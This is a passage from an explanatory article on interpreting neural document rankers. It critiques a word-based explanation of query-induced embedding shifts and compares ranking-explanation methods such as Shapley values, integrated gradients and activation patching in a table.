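To explain a result, they convert the change Δ*d* back to 1,024 numbers with the pseudoinverse of *P*, the closest thing to an inverse that such a matrix has, and list the vocabulary words whose embeddings point in the most similar direction. In their example, the change for a relevant document points towards "Peso" and "Mexico", and the change for an irrelevant one towards "Raining" and "Sky".

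Saxena and colleagues say that these words are not post-hoc explanations, because they correspond directly to the calculation that changed the ranking. That is true of Δ*d*, which the model computes, but the step from Δ*d* to words comes afterwards and doesn't affect the score. This step compares a change in whole-text vectors with the embeddings of single tokens, and the training described doesn't require the two to share a meaning. The words also don't have to occur in the document, and their cosines don't add up to the change in score.

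Even a perfect label for Δ*d* would explain only the adjustment, not the original similarity between the query and the document. Saxena and colleagues checked the words by inspecting selected queries. A stronger test would be to remove the part of Δ*d* that points towards "Mexico" and measure whether the relevant document drops in the ranking.

### Questions about one ranking

For the ranking that puts A above B, each method answers a different question:

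| Question | Method | What it can't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which matches give A its lead in the last step? | Reading the score | How context shaped the embeddings |
| Would A stay ahead without "pain"? | Deleting the word and running the ranker again | What happens if "rash" goes too |
| Which words does A need to stay above B? | EXS | How large each word's share of the lead is |
| How much does each word add, averaged over all combinations? | Shapley values | Which match the ranker actually used |
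| Which words hold the whole list in this order? | RankingSHAP, RankSHAP | Why A in particular ranks where it does |
| Which words supplied the information in an embedding? | Integrated gradients through the encoder | What would happen if someone deleted those words |
| Which parts of the network respond to a repeated word? | Activation patching | Which words of A matter most |
| In which direction did the query move A's vector? | IMRNNs | Why A was similar to the query in the first place |

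The answers can differ without any of them being wrong. In the MaxSim scores, A's whole lead comes from "pain", yet without that word A would still rank above B, scoring 0.70 to B's 0.60.
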